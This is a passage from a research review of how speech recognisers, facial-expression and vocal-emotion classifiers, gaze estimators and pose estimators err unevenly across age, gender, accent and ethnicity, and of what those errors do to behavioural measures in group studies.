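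The groups with the most transcription errors also differed between models. Whisper-medium had a higher error rate for people aged 46 to 65 (11.8 per cent) than for any younger group, while Qwen3-ASR had its lowest error rate for the same people (2.8 per cent). Qwen3-ASR made more than twice as many errors on men as on women in Fair-Speech, but the same number on both in Common Voice. A laboratory that changes its recogniser halfway through a project could therefore reverse an age difference in its data, and a gap measured on one collection may not hold on another.

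### Sixteen systems in four years

Ginjala and colleagues compared model designs, while Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested the trend over time. They ran 16 well-known recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's Deepspeech to Meta's Omnilingual, on eight datasets drawn from four collections of accented English. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language, and one collection covered regional accents of Britain and Ireland. None of the developers had used these datasets in their own published tests.

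The gap for each dataset is the error rate for the accent that recognisers transcribed worst, minus the rate for a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ran from 9 percentage points, for Irish against southern British speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented against American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. Newer systems had smaller gaps to a statistically significant degree in only two of the eight datasets, where the rank correlation between release date and gap was −0.75 and −0.60. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the last.

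Even those two trends are shaky. In the Irish and southern British data, Metzger and colleagues found that the gap had widened again with each of the last four releases, and that the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period. In the other dataset, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speakers still had a gap of 10 points.

Their explanation is that developers maintain performance on the kinds of speech they test. A company that releases a new recogniser runs it on standard benchmarks, partly to advertise its performance and partly to check that nothing has got worse. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 such evaluations in the technical reports for the 16 systems, and only 12 considered accent diversity. Every system was tested on mainstream American English, often in several settings. Developers may therefore not notice if a new version gets worse on Vietnamese-accented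 English.

When a later system did worse than an earlier one, the average loss was larger for the hardest accent than for the standard one in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. In the scripted recordings where Vietnamese-accented speakers fared worst, for instance, the average loss was 11.3 points for them and 3.9 for Americans. The largest single loss was 65 points, for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, in the move from a version of Whisper to the Meta system released next.

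This evidence about benchmarks is only suggestive, because error rates for accents can vary more when they are high, regardless of what developers test. Nobody has compared companies that check accents with otherwise similar companies that do not.

The study's design also makes the results look somewhat worse than a careful user would find them. It uses the hardest accent in each dataset, which guarantees a large gap. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about −0.5 to count as significant, so a slow improvement could go undetected. For one set of unscripted recordings, the American comparison was a single clip that one of the researchers recorded. The sequence also mixes products with different aims. The Meta system behind the 65-point loss was meant to cover more than a thousand languages, and a researcher transcribing English would have had no reason to switch to it.

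Ginjala and colleagues measured Qwen3-ASR's small accent gap on Common Voice, which several of the developers in Metzger and colleagues' sample use as a benchmark. Common Voice's sentences come from Wikipedia, which is standard training text for language models. Ginjala and colleagues doubt that memorised text explains their results, because the racial gap persisted and the models stayed ahead on badly damaged audio. Even so, good results on a familiar collection are weaker evidence than good results on recordings that developers have never used. Someone would have to run the 2026 models on Metzger and colleagues' datasets to compare them directly with the systems in that study.

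Using a larger model does not seem to be enough. Mojarad and Tang compared larger or better-trained versions of the same model and found fewer errors overall, but no consistent reduction in the effect of the missing verb or the shortened consonant. Training on the neglected speech helps somewhat. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a dialect classifier to choose recordings for retraining, which reduced the relative gap between African American and mainstream American English by 38.9 per cent. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), working with recordings of tutors, also reduced the bias but did not remove it.

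Retraining on one corpus can also make a model worse on other recordings. When Li and colleagues retrained Whisper on the African American corpus, its average error on that corpus fell from 34 to 27 per cent, but on the Princeville film it rose from 29 to 82 per cent. This may be because the model adapted to the corpus's recordings and transcription habits as much as to the dialect.

### Children, learners and impaired speech

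Most of this research concerns adults speaking English. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine company systems and three models of their own on Dutch and Flemish. Their recordings covered native speakers (children, teenagers and older adults) and children and adults still learning the language.

The 12 recognisers differed greatly in overall accuracy but mostly had trouble with the same groups of speakers. Among native speakers of Dutch, all 12 did best on teenagers, and children generally had the highest error rates in both countries. The recognisers did much worse on learners than on native speakers, and limited command of the language mattered more than gender or regional accent. Zhang and colleagues infer that ordinary training data already contain enough variation in age, gender and region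 for recognisers to handle much of it. This partly supports the readiness view, but the groups still badly served are the ones scarce in ordinary recordings. Zhang and colleagues also found that companies' updates did not always improve accuracy or shrink the gaps.

Error rates for children depend heavily on the choice of model. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) brings together earlier tests of Whisper on the same collection's Dutch children, in which error rates before any retraining ranged from 9.4 to 43 per cent. A transcript of a lesson is quite usable at 9.4 per cent, but at 43 per cent nearly every second word is wrong, and a study of how pupils and teachers share the talk would be comparing a good transcript of the teacher with a poor one of the pupils.

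Zhang and colleagues also tested one man with severe dysarthria, a condition that impairs control of the muscles used in speech. All 12 recognisers did very badly. Google's Chirp 2, the most accurate on everyone else, was the worst on him, largely because it produced words he had not said. One speaker cannot represent everyone with the condition, but this result shows that the best recogniser on average may be a poor choice for a particular participant.

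### Words nobody said

Computer scientists call such output hallucination. Unlike misheard speech, hallucinated text may bear no relation to the sound. It can be a fluent sentence or a repeated phrase, as when Hur and colleagues' classroom transcripts filled up with "Yeah."

*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke and a different group of colleagues, drew attention to the problem. According to Ginjala and colleagues' summary, about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts contained invented text, and 38 per cent of those inventions were harmful. The recordings included speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

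Later researchers have identified some of the triggers, including recordings without speech and the speaker's accent. Filtering out quiet passages before transcription helps with the first. On 511 Common Voice utterances by Indian-accented speakers, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 inserted 495 words, or 9.6 for every hundred spoken, compared with about 1 per hundred for American accents. About 43 per cent of the insertions were repetition loops and 48 per cent were small grammatical words. About 9 per cent changed the meaning, as when Whisper transcribed "you should just grow sea monkeys" as "we should just go and see what happens".

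The larger model did worse here than its predecessors, Whisper-medium and Whisper-small, which inserted 1.5 and 3.2 words per hundred for the same speakers. *Transcribing Children's Speech* used the second version of Whisper's large model instead of the third because earlier work found that it invented less text. All five of the new models with a built-in language model inserted fewer than 3.1 words per hundred on the Indian-accented speech, so this failure seems avoidable.

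Silence in a recording can raise error rates more for some accents than for others. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a pause equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's error rate rose more than fourfold on African-accented speech but barely changed on Canadian speech. In meetings where each person wears a headset, most of each person's recording is silence, because other people are talking. Removing the silence before transcription therefore guards against bias as well as saving computing time. Added silence had little effect on the newer Qwen3-ASR and Canary models.

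### What each error does to a behavioural measure

Two recognisers with the same word error rate can have opposite effects on a study. Take a person who speaks 1,000 words in a meeting, and a recogniser that makes 120 errors of a single type:

| Type of error | Word error rate | Words in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions only | 12% | 1,000 |
| Deletions only | 12% | 880 |
| Insertions only | 12% | 1,120 |

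Deletions lower a speaker's measured word count, and insertions raise it. If a recogniser drops 3 per cent of one group's words and 10 per cent of another's, people who said the same amount will seem to differ by about 7 per cent. Whisper-large-v3's errors on Indian-accented speech were mostly insertions, with very few deletions, so its transcripts would contain roughly 9 per cent more words than those speakers said. The overall error rate of 19 per cent doesn't show whether the word count is too high or too low. Speaking time measured from the audio avoids both problems, but its accuracy depends on how well the software separates speakers.

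In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all 12 recognisers had higher error rates on sentences of fewer than five words than on longer ones. Losing a word also matters more in a short turn than in a long complaint. If a recogniser drops speaker D's "Yup" in the meeting described earlier, it erases a whole turn and D's only expression of support.

Published audits tend to leave out agreement noises, hesitations and interruptions, which are much of what group researchers code. Koenecke and colleagues excluded clips with fewer than five words and passages where the interviewer talked over the interviewee. They also deleted "um", "uh", "mhm" and "huh" from both the human and machine transcripts before scoring, because the five products treated these sounds differently. These choices were sensible for comparing the products on equal terms, but the gaps for the excluded speech could be larger or smaller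 than the one they reported, an average word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers against 19 per cent for white speakers.

Substitutions don't change the word count, but they can distort content codes, some more than others. Li and colleagues point out that a recogniser which turns "on the on the rise" into "on the rise" has made two errors in five words without losing any of the meaning. They used a program that scores similarity between sentences to compare Whisper's transcripts with human ones. Of 766 utterances with error rates above 80 per cent, 247 still had at least moderate similarity. A code for the general topic or mood may survive a poor transcript, which would fit the AffCom lab's finding that transcription errors did not significantly harm its sentiment ratings. A code for hedging, repetition or the exact form of a question is much more vulnerable to such errors, and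 a researcher interested in hesitation would count the missing "on the" as lost data.

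## Errors in reading emotion from faces and voices

A transcript records what people said but not how they looked or sounded, so researchers who want that information use classifiers of facial expression and tone of voice. Errors are harder to count here than in speech recognition, because the classifier's output is compared with a label that somebody chose rather than a word that anyone can check against the recording.

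### Two routes from a face to a code

Every system starts with a face detector, which finds the face in each frame so that the program can straighten it and crop out the rest of the picture. Some classifiers then detect action units, which are facial movements such as "cheeks raised" and "lip corners pulled up". The researcher can use these codes as they are or apply a rule that turns combinations of them into emotions. The usual rule counts those two movements together as happiness. Other classifiers label the cropped picture directly with one word from a list, commonly neutral, happy, sad, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted or contemptuous.

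Annotators can label faces with emotion words without special training. AffectNet, a widely used training set, has about 300,000 hand-labelled photographs found through web searches. But annotators' own backgrounds influence the word they choose, as Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Female, white, 27?*. Labelling action units takes trained coders far longer, but these labels describe only facial movement. Whether a face reveals a feeling at all is a separate dispute. The question here is how often a classifier gives the label that a careful human coder would, and for which people.

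One of the programs Pahl and colleagues tested, NISL2020, detects both action units and emotions, so they could compare the two directly. They used posed expressions from 118 people and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and drops when it misses real occurrences or reports false ones. The program scored higher on action units (0.61 for men and 0.56 for women) than on emotions (0.40 for men and 0.44 for women). It detected action units more accurately in men and emotions more accurately in women.

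### Strangers in groups of three

The best evidence for automating this work is the 2015 test by Girard and colleagues. Human coders marked 25 action units, or facial movements, in video of three-person conversations. Women made up 47 per cent of the participants. The researchers ran their classifier on the 12 action units that occurred more than 3 per cent of the time.

The classifier's frame-by-frame agreement with the coders averaged 0.61 on the Matthews correlation, which is calculated from the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives.

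MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that guesses. The nod detector described earlier shows why the percentage of correct answers is an inadequate measure. It caught 40 of 50 nods and mistook 95 of 950 other movements for nods, so it was right 89.5 per cent of the time, but its Matthews correlation is only 0.45.

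If 200 of 1,000 frames contain a smile, a detector that finds 138 of those smiles and reports 62 false ones scores 0.61. Nearly a third of the smiles it reports are false, but its total of 200 is correct because the misses and false alarms cancel out. This probably also explains the other main result. Classifier and coders agreed more closely on the proportion of time that each movement occurred, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The classifier is more reliable for measuring how much each person smiled in an hour than for detecting whether a listener smiled back within half a second.

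Girard and colleagues found small gaps in accuracy by gender and ethnicity and, with few exceptions, little difference by head position or the average brightness of the image. Brightness is useful to check because it depends on both lighting and skin tone. The ethnicity result rests on about a dozen people, and the study did not test the 13 rarer movements. The classifier failed on fewer than 6 per cent of the frames that people could code.

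### Faces the software does not find

A loss of 6 per cent does little harm if it is spread evenly across groups, but Pahl and colleagues found a case where the loss was very uneven. NISL2020 relies on a separate, general-purpose face detector, which found 49 per cent of African American faces and 95 per cent of other faces across their test recordings. Most of the missing faces came from one laboratory collection with a dark blue background and soft lighting. There, the detector found Black women in 20 per cent of frames, Black men in 7 per cent, and everyone else in more than 98 per cent. Raising the contrast of the images did not solve the problem.

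When the detector found a face, NISL2020 coded African Americans almost as well as Euro-Americans (F1 of 0.54 against 0.57). When Pahl and colleagues counted undetected frames as errors, the score fell to 0.18 for African Americans but only to 0.52 for Euro-Americans. A published accuracy figure that covers only detected faces would leave out nearly all of this gap.

The effect on a study depends on how the researcher treats empty frames, those in which the software finds no face. If everyone smiles in 30 per cent of frames and the software records "no smile" for every empty frame, then in the dark blue room Black women would appear to smile 6 per cent of the time, Black men 2 per cent and everyone else about 29 per cent. Leaving out the empty frames avoids that error, but the estimate for some people then comes from a few minutes of video, and these may be unrepresentative, for example if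 they are the minutes when the person leaned towards the lamp.

The problem is smaller in better recording conditions. Pahl and colleagues also used recordings that Girard, Chu and colleagues (2017) had released, with 96 people in 32 groups of three and 172,800 frames coded by experts. These recordings have a bright background, and the detector found 86 per cent of African American faces and 94 per cent of Euro-American faces. By the same arithmetic, a true rate of 30 per cent would be measured as 26 per cent for African American people and 28 per cent for Euro-American people.

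Newer work suggests that face detectors still perform worse for some groups of people. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of faces in 16,256 images from a standard face-detection benchmark. Detection was notably worse for Black faces. When they left one ethnic group at a time out of the training data, leaving out Black faces widened the disparity most, which supports the view that training data matter. Lighting and image quality matter too. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, artificially degraded images and found that commercial detectors performed worst on people who were older, darker-skinned, masculine in appearance or dimly lit.

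### Ready-made action-unit detectors

Most laboratories download a classifier instead of building their own as Girard's team did. Pahl and colleagues tested OpenFace, which they call the most popular open-source detector of action units, on the same three-person groups. Its F1 score, averaged over lowered brows, raised cheeks and raised lip corners, was 0.40. NISL2020 scored 0.51 on the faces it found and 0.44 when the faces it missed were counted as errors. The imaginary smile detector above, with its Matthews correlation of 0.61, would have an F1 of 0.69. The comparison is loose, since F1 also falls when a movement is rare, but a good result for one team's classifier does not show that another's is accurate.

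The ethnic gaps on detected faces did not consistently favour one group. OpenFace did best on African Americans and NISL2020 on Asians, although 62 per cent of the frames in the collections that Pahl and colleagues examined show Euro-Americans. OpenFace was slightly better on men and NISL2020 on women. Both did worse on people wearing glasses, mainly for movements around the eyes. OpenFace's score for detecting raised cheeks fell from 0.49 without glasses to 0.31 with them. Raised cheeks are one of the two movements usually used to code happiness, so the software may rate people wearing glasses as slightly less happy than others.

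Age produced the largest differences:

| Age | People tested | F1 score, NISL2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 166 | 0.62 |
| 25–34 | 219 | 0.60 |
| 35–44 | 23 | 0.57 |
| 45–54 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 55–64 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 65–74 | 5 | 0.36 |

About 89 per cent of the frames used to train NISL2020 to detect action units show people aged 15 to 34, so a drop in performance among older adults is expected. The size of the drop is less certain, because much of the older sample came from a single collection of patients with shoulder pain, and its images are poor. Children were nearly as scarce in the training data as older adults, but their recordings are of very high quality, and NISL2020 scored 0.72 on them. Age is therefore confounded with image quality, much as dialect was with microphone in the speech corpora. Whichever factor caused the drop, researchers studying ordinary workplaces, where many people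 are over 45, should test the software on that age group before using it.

### Smiling faces with negative labels

Public attention to bias in face analysis dates largely from 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender. Using photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, it found the programs least accurate for darker-skinned women. It did not test emotion recognition. Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, from the same year, audited commercial emotion recognition programs, but with a small set of faces and only two racial categories.

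Khan and Stinson (2025) used seven categories in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*. They took two high-scoring models, one trained on AffectNet and one on a similar collection, RAF-DB, and ran them on FairFace, which has 108,000 photographs in which observers labelled each person's apparent race. They then drew up to 50 photographs for each combination of race and predicted emotion, 2,650 in all, and judged for themselves which faces were smiling and which were neutral. The table covers the faces that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous.

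| Observed race | Actually smiling | Actually neutral | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 73% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83% |
| Black | 33% | 51.2% | 84% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89% |

The differences from White faces were statistically significant for every group on neutral expressions, and for every group except Latino and Middle Eastern faces on smiles.

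The figures give the share of negative labels that fell on smiling faces, which does not quite establish that the models mistake a Black person's smile for anger more often than a White person's. Testing that requires the share of smiles that received a negative label. The first share can differ between groups even when the second is the same. For example, a classifier might give a negative label to 5 per cent of smiles and 80 per cent of scowls in every group. In a group with 500 smiling and 100 scowling photographs, it would give 25 wrong negative labels and 80 right ones, so 24 per cent of the negative labels would fall on smiles. In a group with 700 smiling and 80 scowling photographs, it would give 35 wrong ones and 64 right ones, and the share would be 35 per cent. This difference is about as large as the gap between White and East Asian faces in the table, and it comes entirely from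 the numbers of smiles and scowls in the photographs.

The last column makes this innocent explanation less plausible. If error rates were equal, 84 per cent for Black faces and 56 per cent for White ones would mean that scowls and other negative expressions, relative to smiles and neutral faces, were about four times rarer in the photographs of Black people. That is possible in a collection of web photographs, but some real bias in the models seems more likely, though how much is unclear. Khan and Stinson counted a smile only if the lips were parted, so closed-mouth smiles are in neither column, and the same researchers who suspected bias judged the expressions. Counting the negative labels among all the smiling faces of each race would settle the question without new photographs.

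The training collections are a plausible cause. In Khan and Stinson's samples of 381 photographs from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, only 4 per cent showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few to test whether the original annotators had themselves labelled dark-skinned people as angrier. Although both collections are presented as showing natural expressions, about 41 per cent of the sampled photographs looked posed, unlike most expressions in meetings. Signs of posing included a studio backdrop or a recognisable actor.

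*Faces of Fairness* (2025) found that, on average across the expression models it tested, race was the attribute with the most bias and age the one with the least. The results of Pahl and colleagues would lead one to expect the opposite order. However, *Faces of Fairness* tested emotion labels, while Pahl and colleagues tested muscle movements on different pictures. A laboratory cannot tell from either study which of its own participants its software will work worst for.

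### Open mouths and surprise

Developers train these models mostly on adults, but researchers also use them on children, in classrooms and in studies of development. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five freely available models, all trained to label emotions on AffectNet, on four collections of children's photographs. On studio portraits of children posing exaggerated expressions, four of the five were right at least 89 per cent of the time. On a more varied collection of 1,192 photographs of children aged two to eight, accuracy was between 49 and 64 per cent. Untrained adults also find these photographs hard, and label 66 per cent of them correctly.

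Averaged over the five models, accuracy in the varied collection was 0.69 when the child's mouth was closed and 0.46 when it was open. Part of that difference arises because the open-mouth and closed-mouth photographs contain different mixes of expressions. After Hallmen and colleagues adjusted for this, a gap of 0.10 to 0.21 remained, depending on the model. In 65 per cent of the open-mouth errors, the model's answer was "surprised". The share of models predicting surprise rose with jaw drop, from 7 per cent for the third of photographs with the least to 21 per cent for the middle third and 51 per cent for the third with the most. Two of the models, rather than human coders, measured the jaw drop, but the two gave nearly identical results.

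Race affected accuracy less. Accuracy was 0.61 for White children, 0.60 for Black children and 0.53 for South Asian children. Hallmen and colleagues treat the South Asian figure as exploratory because it comes from only ten children. They argue that skin tone cannot explain the lower accuracy, since the models did about equally well on Black and White children, and suggest that the training photographs include few South Asian faces.

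This can be reconciled with Khan and Stinson's results, because Hallmen and colleagues measured how often a model was right, while Khan and Stinson looked at which wrong answers it gave. A model could be wrong equally often about Black and White faces but tend to mislabel one group as angry and the other as surprised. The pictures also differ, since portraits made for research are more evenly lit than photographs from the web.

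The finding about open mouths is probably the more important one for research on groups, because people open their mouths to talk. Suppose a classifier labels 40 per cent of open-mouth frames and 10 per cent of closed-mouth frames as surprise, rates within the range of the five models. Two people sit through a meeting in which nothing surprises them. One talks a lot and has an open mouth in 20 per cent of frames, and the other says little and has an open mouth in 5 per cent. The classifier will label 16 per cent of the talker's frames as surprise and about 12 per cent of the listener's. Any group that talks more, whether managers, men or native speakers, would be coded as more surprised.

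This is an inference, because the children in the photographs were holding an expression, and adults in mid-sentence may affect the models differently. But Hallmen and colleagues' results on video are consistent with it. They tested the five models on short clips of children reacting spontaneously, and accuracy on one collection was between 30 and 42 per cent. Always answering "happy" would have been right 34 per cent of the time. They attribute the low accuracy partly to talking, which deforms the face more than the emotion does.

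A laboratory can use data it already has to test whether software codes speech as surprise, by comparing each person's rate of surprise while speaking and while listening. The problem is easier to handle when the software codes action units, which describe individual facial movements. "Jaw dropped" correctly describes someone saying "ah", and the researcher can disregard it whenever the microphone shows that the person was talking. If the software gives only a single emotion word, the researcher can't separate out the jaw movement.

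Group researchers already depend on such software. In *Facially Expressive People are More Popular in Newly Formed Groups*, Balabanova, Kavanagh and colleagues recorded 256 strangers in 72 small online groups and measured their expressiveness automatically. Talking moves the face, and talkative people may also become popular for what they say, so a link between expressiveness and popularity is more informative if the measure excludes the movements of speech.

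### Refitting the last layer

Hallmen and colleagues also traced the errors to the models' final layer. These models first turn a face into a long list of numbers, and the final layer turns those numbers into an emotion word. The researchers left the earlier layers unchanged, trained a new final layer on photographs of some of the children, and tested it on other children. Accuracy rose from 0.48–0.66 to 0.75–0.91. So the earlier layers already captured the differences between children's expressions, but the original final layer, trained on adults, put the boundaries between emotions in the wrong places.

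Refitting the final layer of each of the five models on adults and children together raised accuracy by 0.13 to 0.28 on the two largest collections of children's photographs and lowered accuracy on adults by at most 0.015. One model's accuracy on open-mouth photographs rose from 0.49 to 0.85, and the rate at which it wrongly coded surprise fell from 0.38 to 0.07. Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 25 children, each of whom contributed about eight photographs.

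The repair did not carry over reliably to new collections. When Hallmen and colleagues refitted the layer on three collections and tested it on the fourth, two models gained 0.04 or 0.05 on average, one gained almost nothing and two got worse. Each collection seems to need its own boundaries. The refitted models also did much better than the 66 per cent that untrained adults manage, which may mean that they had learned how the children in one collection pose when a researcher asks for "fear". A laboratory that wants this benefit has to label faces from its own recordings, and a gain on portraits may not carry over to conversation, where the unrepaired models were close to guessing.

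### Tone of voice

The reference labels for vocal-emotion classifiers are usually listeners' judgements. Developers who test these classifiers for bias have mostly compared men and women. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) reports lower scores for women's speech than for men's on both test sets. On the less strict of two measures, the scores were 45.8 for women and 50.4 for men on one set, and 28.6 for women and 44.8 for men on the developers' in-house recordings. The training set contained more speech from men, which the developers think likely contributed to the gap.

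Balancing the recordings would not fully fix this. *CO-VADA* (2025) describes a similar remedy, which adds copies of training clips converted into other voices. The gap in the classifier's sensitivity between men and women was 0.38 for happy speech and 0.29 for neutral speech before the remedy, and 0.37 and 0.25 after it. Accuracy hardly changed, but a gap of 0.37 would still obscure most real differences between men and women in how often they sound happy.

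A repair in one language may also fail in another. Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025), in *Is It Still Fair?*, trained classifiers on American English podcasts, adapted them to Taiwanese Mandarin and tested them on podcasts in both. They scored each classifier by averaging sensitivity and specificity, so guessing earns 50 per cent. On anger in Mandarin, three methods of adaptation gave these results:

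| Method of adaptation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 58% | 70% |
| Adversarial | 64% | 48% |
| Phonetic anchoring | 58% | 72% |

The classifier performs worse for men or for women depending on the method. Upadhyay and colleagues added a technique that reweights the English training data to balance the sexes. The difference between men and women in how often the classifier reported anger fell from 0.38 to 0.16 in English. In Mandarin it fell from 0.53 to 0.32, twice the English figure.

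These gaps are also unstable. The paper gives two sets of results for that reweighted classifier. On Mandarin anger, it scores about eight points higher for women than for men in one set and about eight points lower in the other. A laboratory could rerun its analysis and find that the bias had reversed. The best results came from a method that used Mandarin speech, labelled by speaker gender, to train the classifier to discard clues to gender. It scored 68 per cent for men and 70 per cent for women on Mandarin anger. As with the children's faces, reducing the bias required recordings from the population that the researchers wanted to study.

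Newer models that take in speech and text together have not removed the problem. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) compares several of them across languages and finds that English is generally the easiest and Japanese the hardest. Adding the transcript to the sound often makes a model more accurate, but in some models it widens the gender gap. A model may also have a smaller gender gap than other models in one language and a larger one in another. A company study that covers offices in Tokyo and Chicago would therefore measure emotion with different accuracy in each, even if it used the same software.

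Evidence on accent and dialect is thinner, and the closest comes from text. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examines stereotyped readings of anger by emotion classifiers run on tweets that contain varying amounts of African American English. For the tweets with the most dialect features, the researchers accepted labels only from African American annotators fluent in the dialect, so that an outsider's misreading could not count as the right answer. Tweets carry no tone of voice, so this work cannot show how a classifier would respond to the same person's recorded speech. It is relevant, though, to studies that transcribe a meeting and then run an emotion classifier on the transcript. For speakers of African American English, that text contains both the dialect and the speech recogniser's errors.

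## Errors in tracking gaze, gesture and who is speaking

Unlike speech recognisers and emotion classifiers, programs that track gaze, gesture and speaking turns estimate directions, positions and times. Researchers can therefore measure the errors in degrees, centimetres and seconds, and calculate when an error is big enough to change a code. But few people have checked whether the errors are larger for some participants than for others.

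### Gaze direction and angular error

A laboratory can measure gaze with infrared cameras and a geometric model of the eyeball, but this takes special equipment and calibration for each person. Appearance-based gaze estimation needs only an ordinary camera. A neural network learns from pictures of people whose gaze direction is known. Given a new face, it estimates the gaze direction as two angles, one horizontal and one vertical.

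The angular error is the angle between the estimated arrow, v̂, and the true one, v:

error = arccos[ (v · v̂) / (|v| |v̂|) ]

An angular error in gaze direction shifts the estimated point of gaze by d × tan(error) at a distance d. At 2 metres, an error of 10 degrees shifts it by about 35 cm.

Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, compared gaze-estimation errors across ethnic groups and between men and women. The two image collections they used had no demographic labels, so they ran a classifier to estimate ethnicity and gender from each face, had a person correct its apparent mistakes, and left out faces whose ethnicity was unclear. The labels therefore reflect how people look to others, with ethnicity divided into three broad categories.

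They trained five models on a collection called Gaze360, in which images of Caucasian people outnumber those of African Americans by about nine to one (118,650 to 12,950). They tested the models on Gaze360 and on GazeCapture, a collection that the models had not trained on. The average errors were:

| Model | Gaze360, Caucasian | Gaze360, African American | GazeCapture, Caucasian | GazeCapture, African American |
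|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8° | 10.7° | 16.8° | 21.2° |
| GazeTR | 10.2° | 11.7° | 19.5° | 20.0° |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4° | 11.8° | 18.1° | 19.7° |
| PureGaze | 10.7° | 12.3° | 16.4° | 18.6° |
| MCGaze | 10.3° | 11.7° | 40.8° | 37.7° |

On the familiar collection, every model was slightly less accurate for African Americans. On the new one, errors rose for everyone and CrossGaze's gap grew from 0.8 to 4.4 degrees. MCGaze's gap reversed, but its errors of about 40 degrees were too large for it to be useful for either group.

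A study's own recordings are always a new collection, so the GazeCapture columns are the better guide to the errors a laboratory should expect. They may overstate those errors somewhat, because GazeCapture's labels did not give gaze direction in three dimensions and the researchers had to convert them. The significance tests overstate significance because they treat every image as independent, although each person appears in many.

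Differences between men and women were mostly smaller. On Gaze360 all five models had larger errors for men, by 0.2 to 0.8 degrees.

### Who looks at whom around a table

At a distance of 2 metres, CrossGaze's errors on GazeCapture amount to about 60 cm for Caucasian people and 77 cm for African Americans, both roughly the distance between neighbouring chairs.

When people sit evenly spaced around a circular table, the angle between two neighbours, seen from any other seat, is 180 degrees divided by the number of people, whatever the size of the table. In a group of six that is 30 degrees. If the software assigns each glance to the person closest to the estimated direction, a sideways error of more than 15 degrees assigns it to the wrong person.

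An average error of 16.8 degrees does not send most glances astray, because part of the error is vertical and many errors are smaller than average. If errors scatter equally in all directions and follow a bell curve, the software would correctly credit these shares of glances at someone with a neighbour on each side:

| People at the table | Angle between neighbours | Average error 9.8° | 10.7° | 16.8° | 21.2° |
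|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | over 99% | over 99% | 91% | 82% |
| 6 | 30° | 94% | 92% | 74% | 63% |
| 8 | 22.5° | 85% | 81% | 60% | 49% |

With the smaller errors, the ethnic gap hardly matters in a group of four or six. With the larger errors, the software would miss 11 more of every hundred glances at the chair of a six-person meeting when the person looking is African American. It would record those glances as directed at the people sitting beside the chair, who would then seem to attract more attention than they did.

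This calculation treats errors as random, but averages cannot show whether they are. If the software always places one participant's gaze 20 degrees too far left, then in a group of six it will assign nearly all of that person's glances to the wrong participant. A constant error is easier to correct than a random one. Calibrating a model to the individual improves its accuracy, and researchers could collect the calibration data by asking each participant to look at each of the others in turn before the meeting starts.

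### Rebalancing the training images

Because some groups had far fewer training images than others, Akgül and colleagues tried three standard ways of rebalancing the data: duplicating images from the smaller groups until the groups were equal in size, drawing those images more often during training, and giving more weight to errors on them.

None of the three methods worked consistently. All three shrank PureGaze's gap between Caucasian and African American faces on Gaze360, from 1.5 degrees to between 0.7 and 1.2. Duplication widened CrossGaze's gap on Gaze360 from 0.8 to 1.5 degrees but narrowed it on GazeCapture from 4.4 to 3.2. Drawing images more often almost removed GazeTR's gap on GazeCapture, but only by raising the average error to 20.6 degrees for both groups, which a laboratory that checked only the gap would have missed.

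The researchers suggest three explanations, which they did not test. If low contrast or poor lighting makes the eyes harder to see in some groups' images, the model learns the noise in those images when they are repeated. The model may also have tied its estimate of gaze to a person's general appearance, and changing the number of images does not undo that. And if one group's pictures come mostly from certain rooms or lighting conditions, balancing the groups leaves the model just as dependent on those settings.

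All three remedies failed, but they reuse the same pictures, so new and more varied pictures might still help. A laboratory cannot, however, expect to fix a skewed collection by reweighting it.

### From video to gesture

To code gestures, researchers usually start with pose estimation, which locates a person's joints in each video frame. In *Computationally Analyzing Politicians’ Body Language Using Pose Estimation*, Rittmann (2025) demonstrates the procedure on two speeches from the German parliament. The program MoveNet shrinks each frame to 256 by 256 pixels and returns 17 points, from the nose and eyes down to the ankles. Each point has a horizontal and a vertical position, given as fractions of the frame, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. MoveNet returns a position even for joints it can barely detect. One speaker's knees and ankles had confidence scores below 0.03, presumably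 because they were out of view.

Rittmann calculates two measures from these positions. Gesticulation is the average distance the wrists move from one frame to the next. Posture is the average height of the higher wrist relative to the shoulder.

A group study would have to adapt the first measure, because positions are fractions of the video frame. Someone sitting close to a shared camera would seem to gesture more than someone at the far end of the table, unless the researcher divided the measured movement by something like shoulder width.

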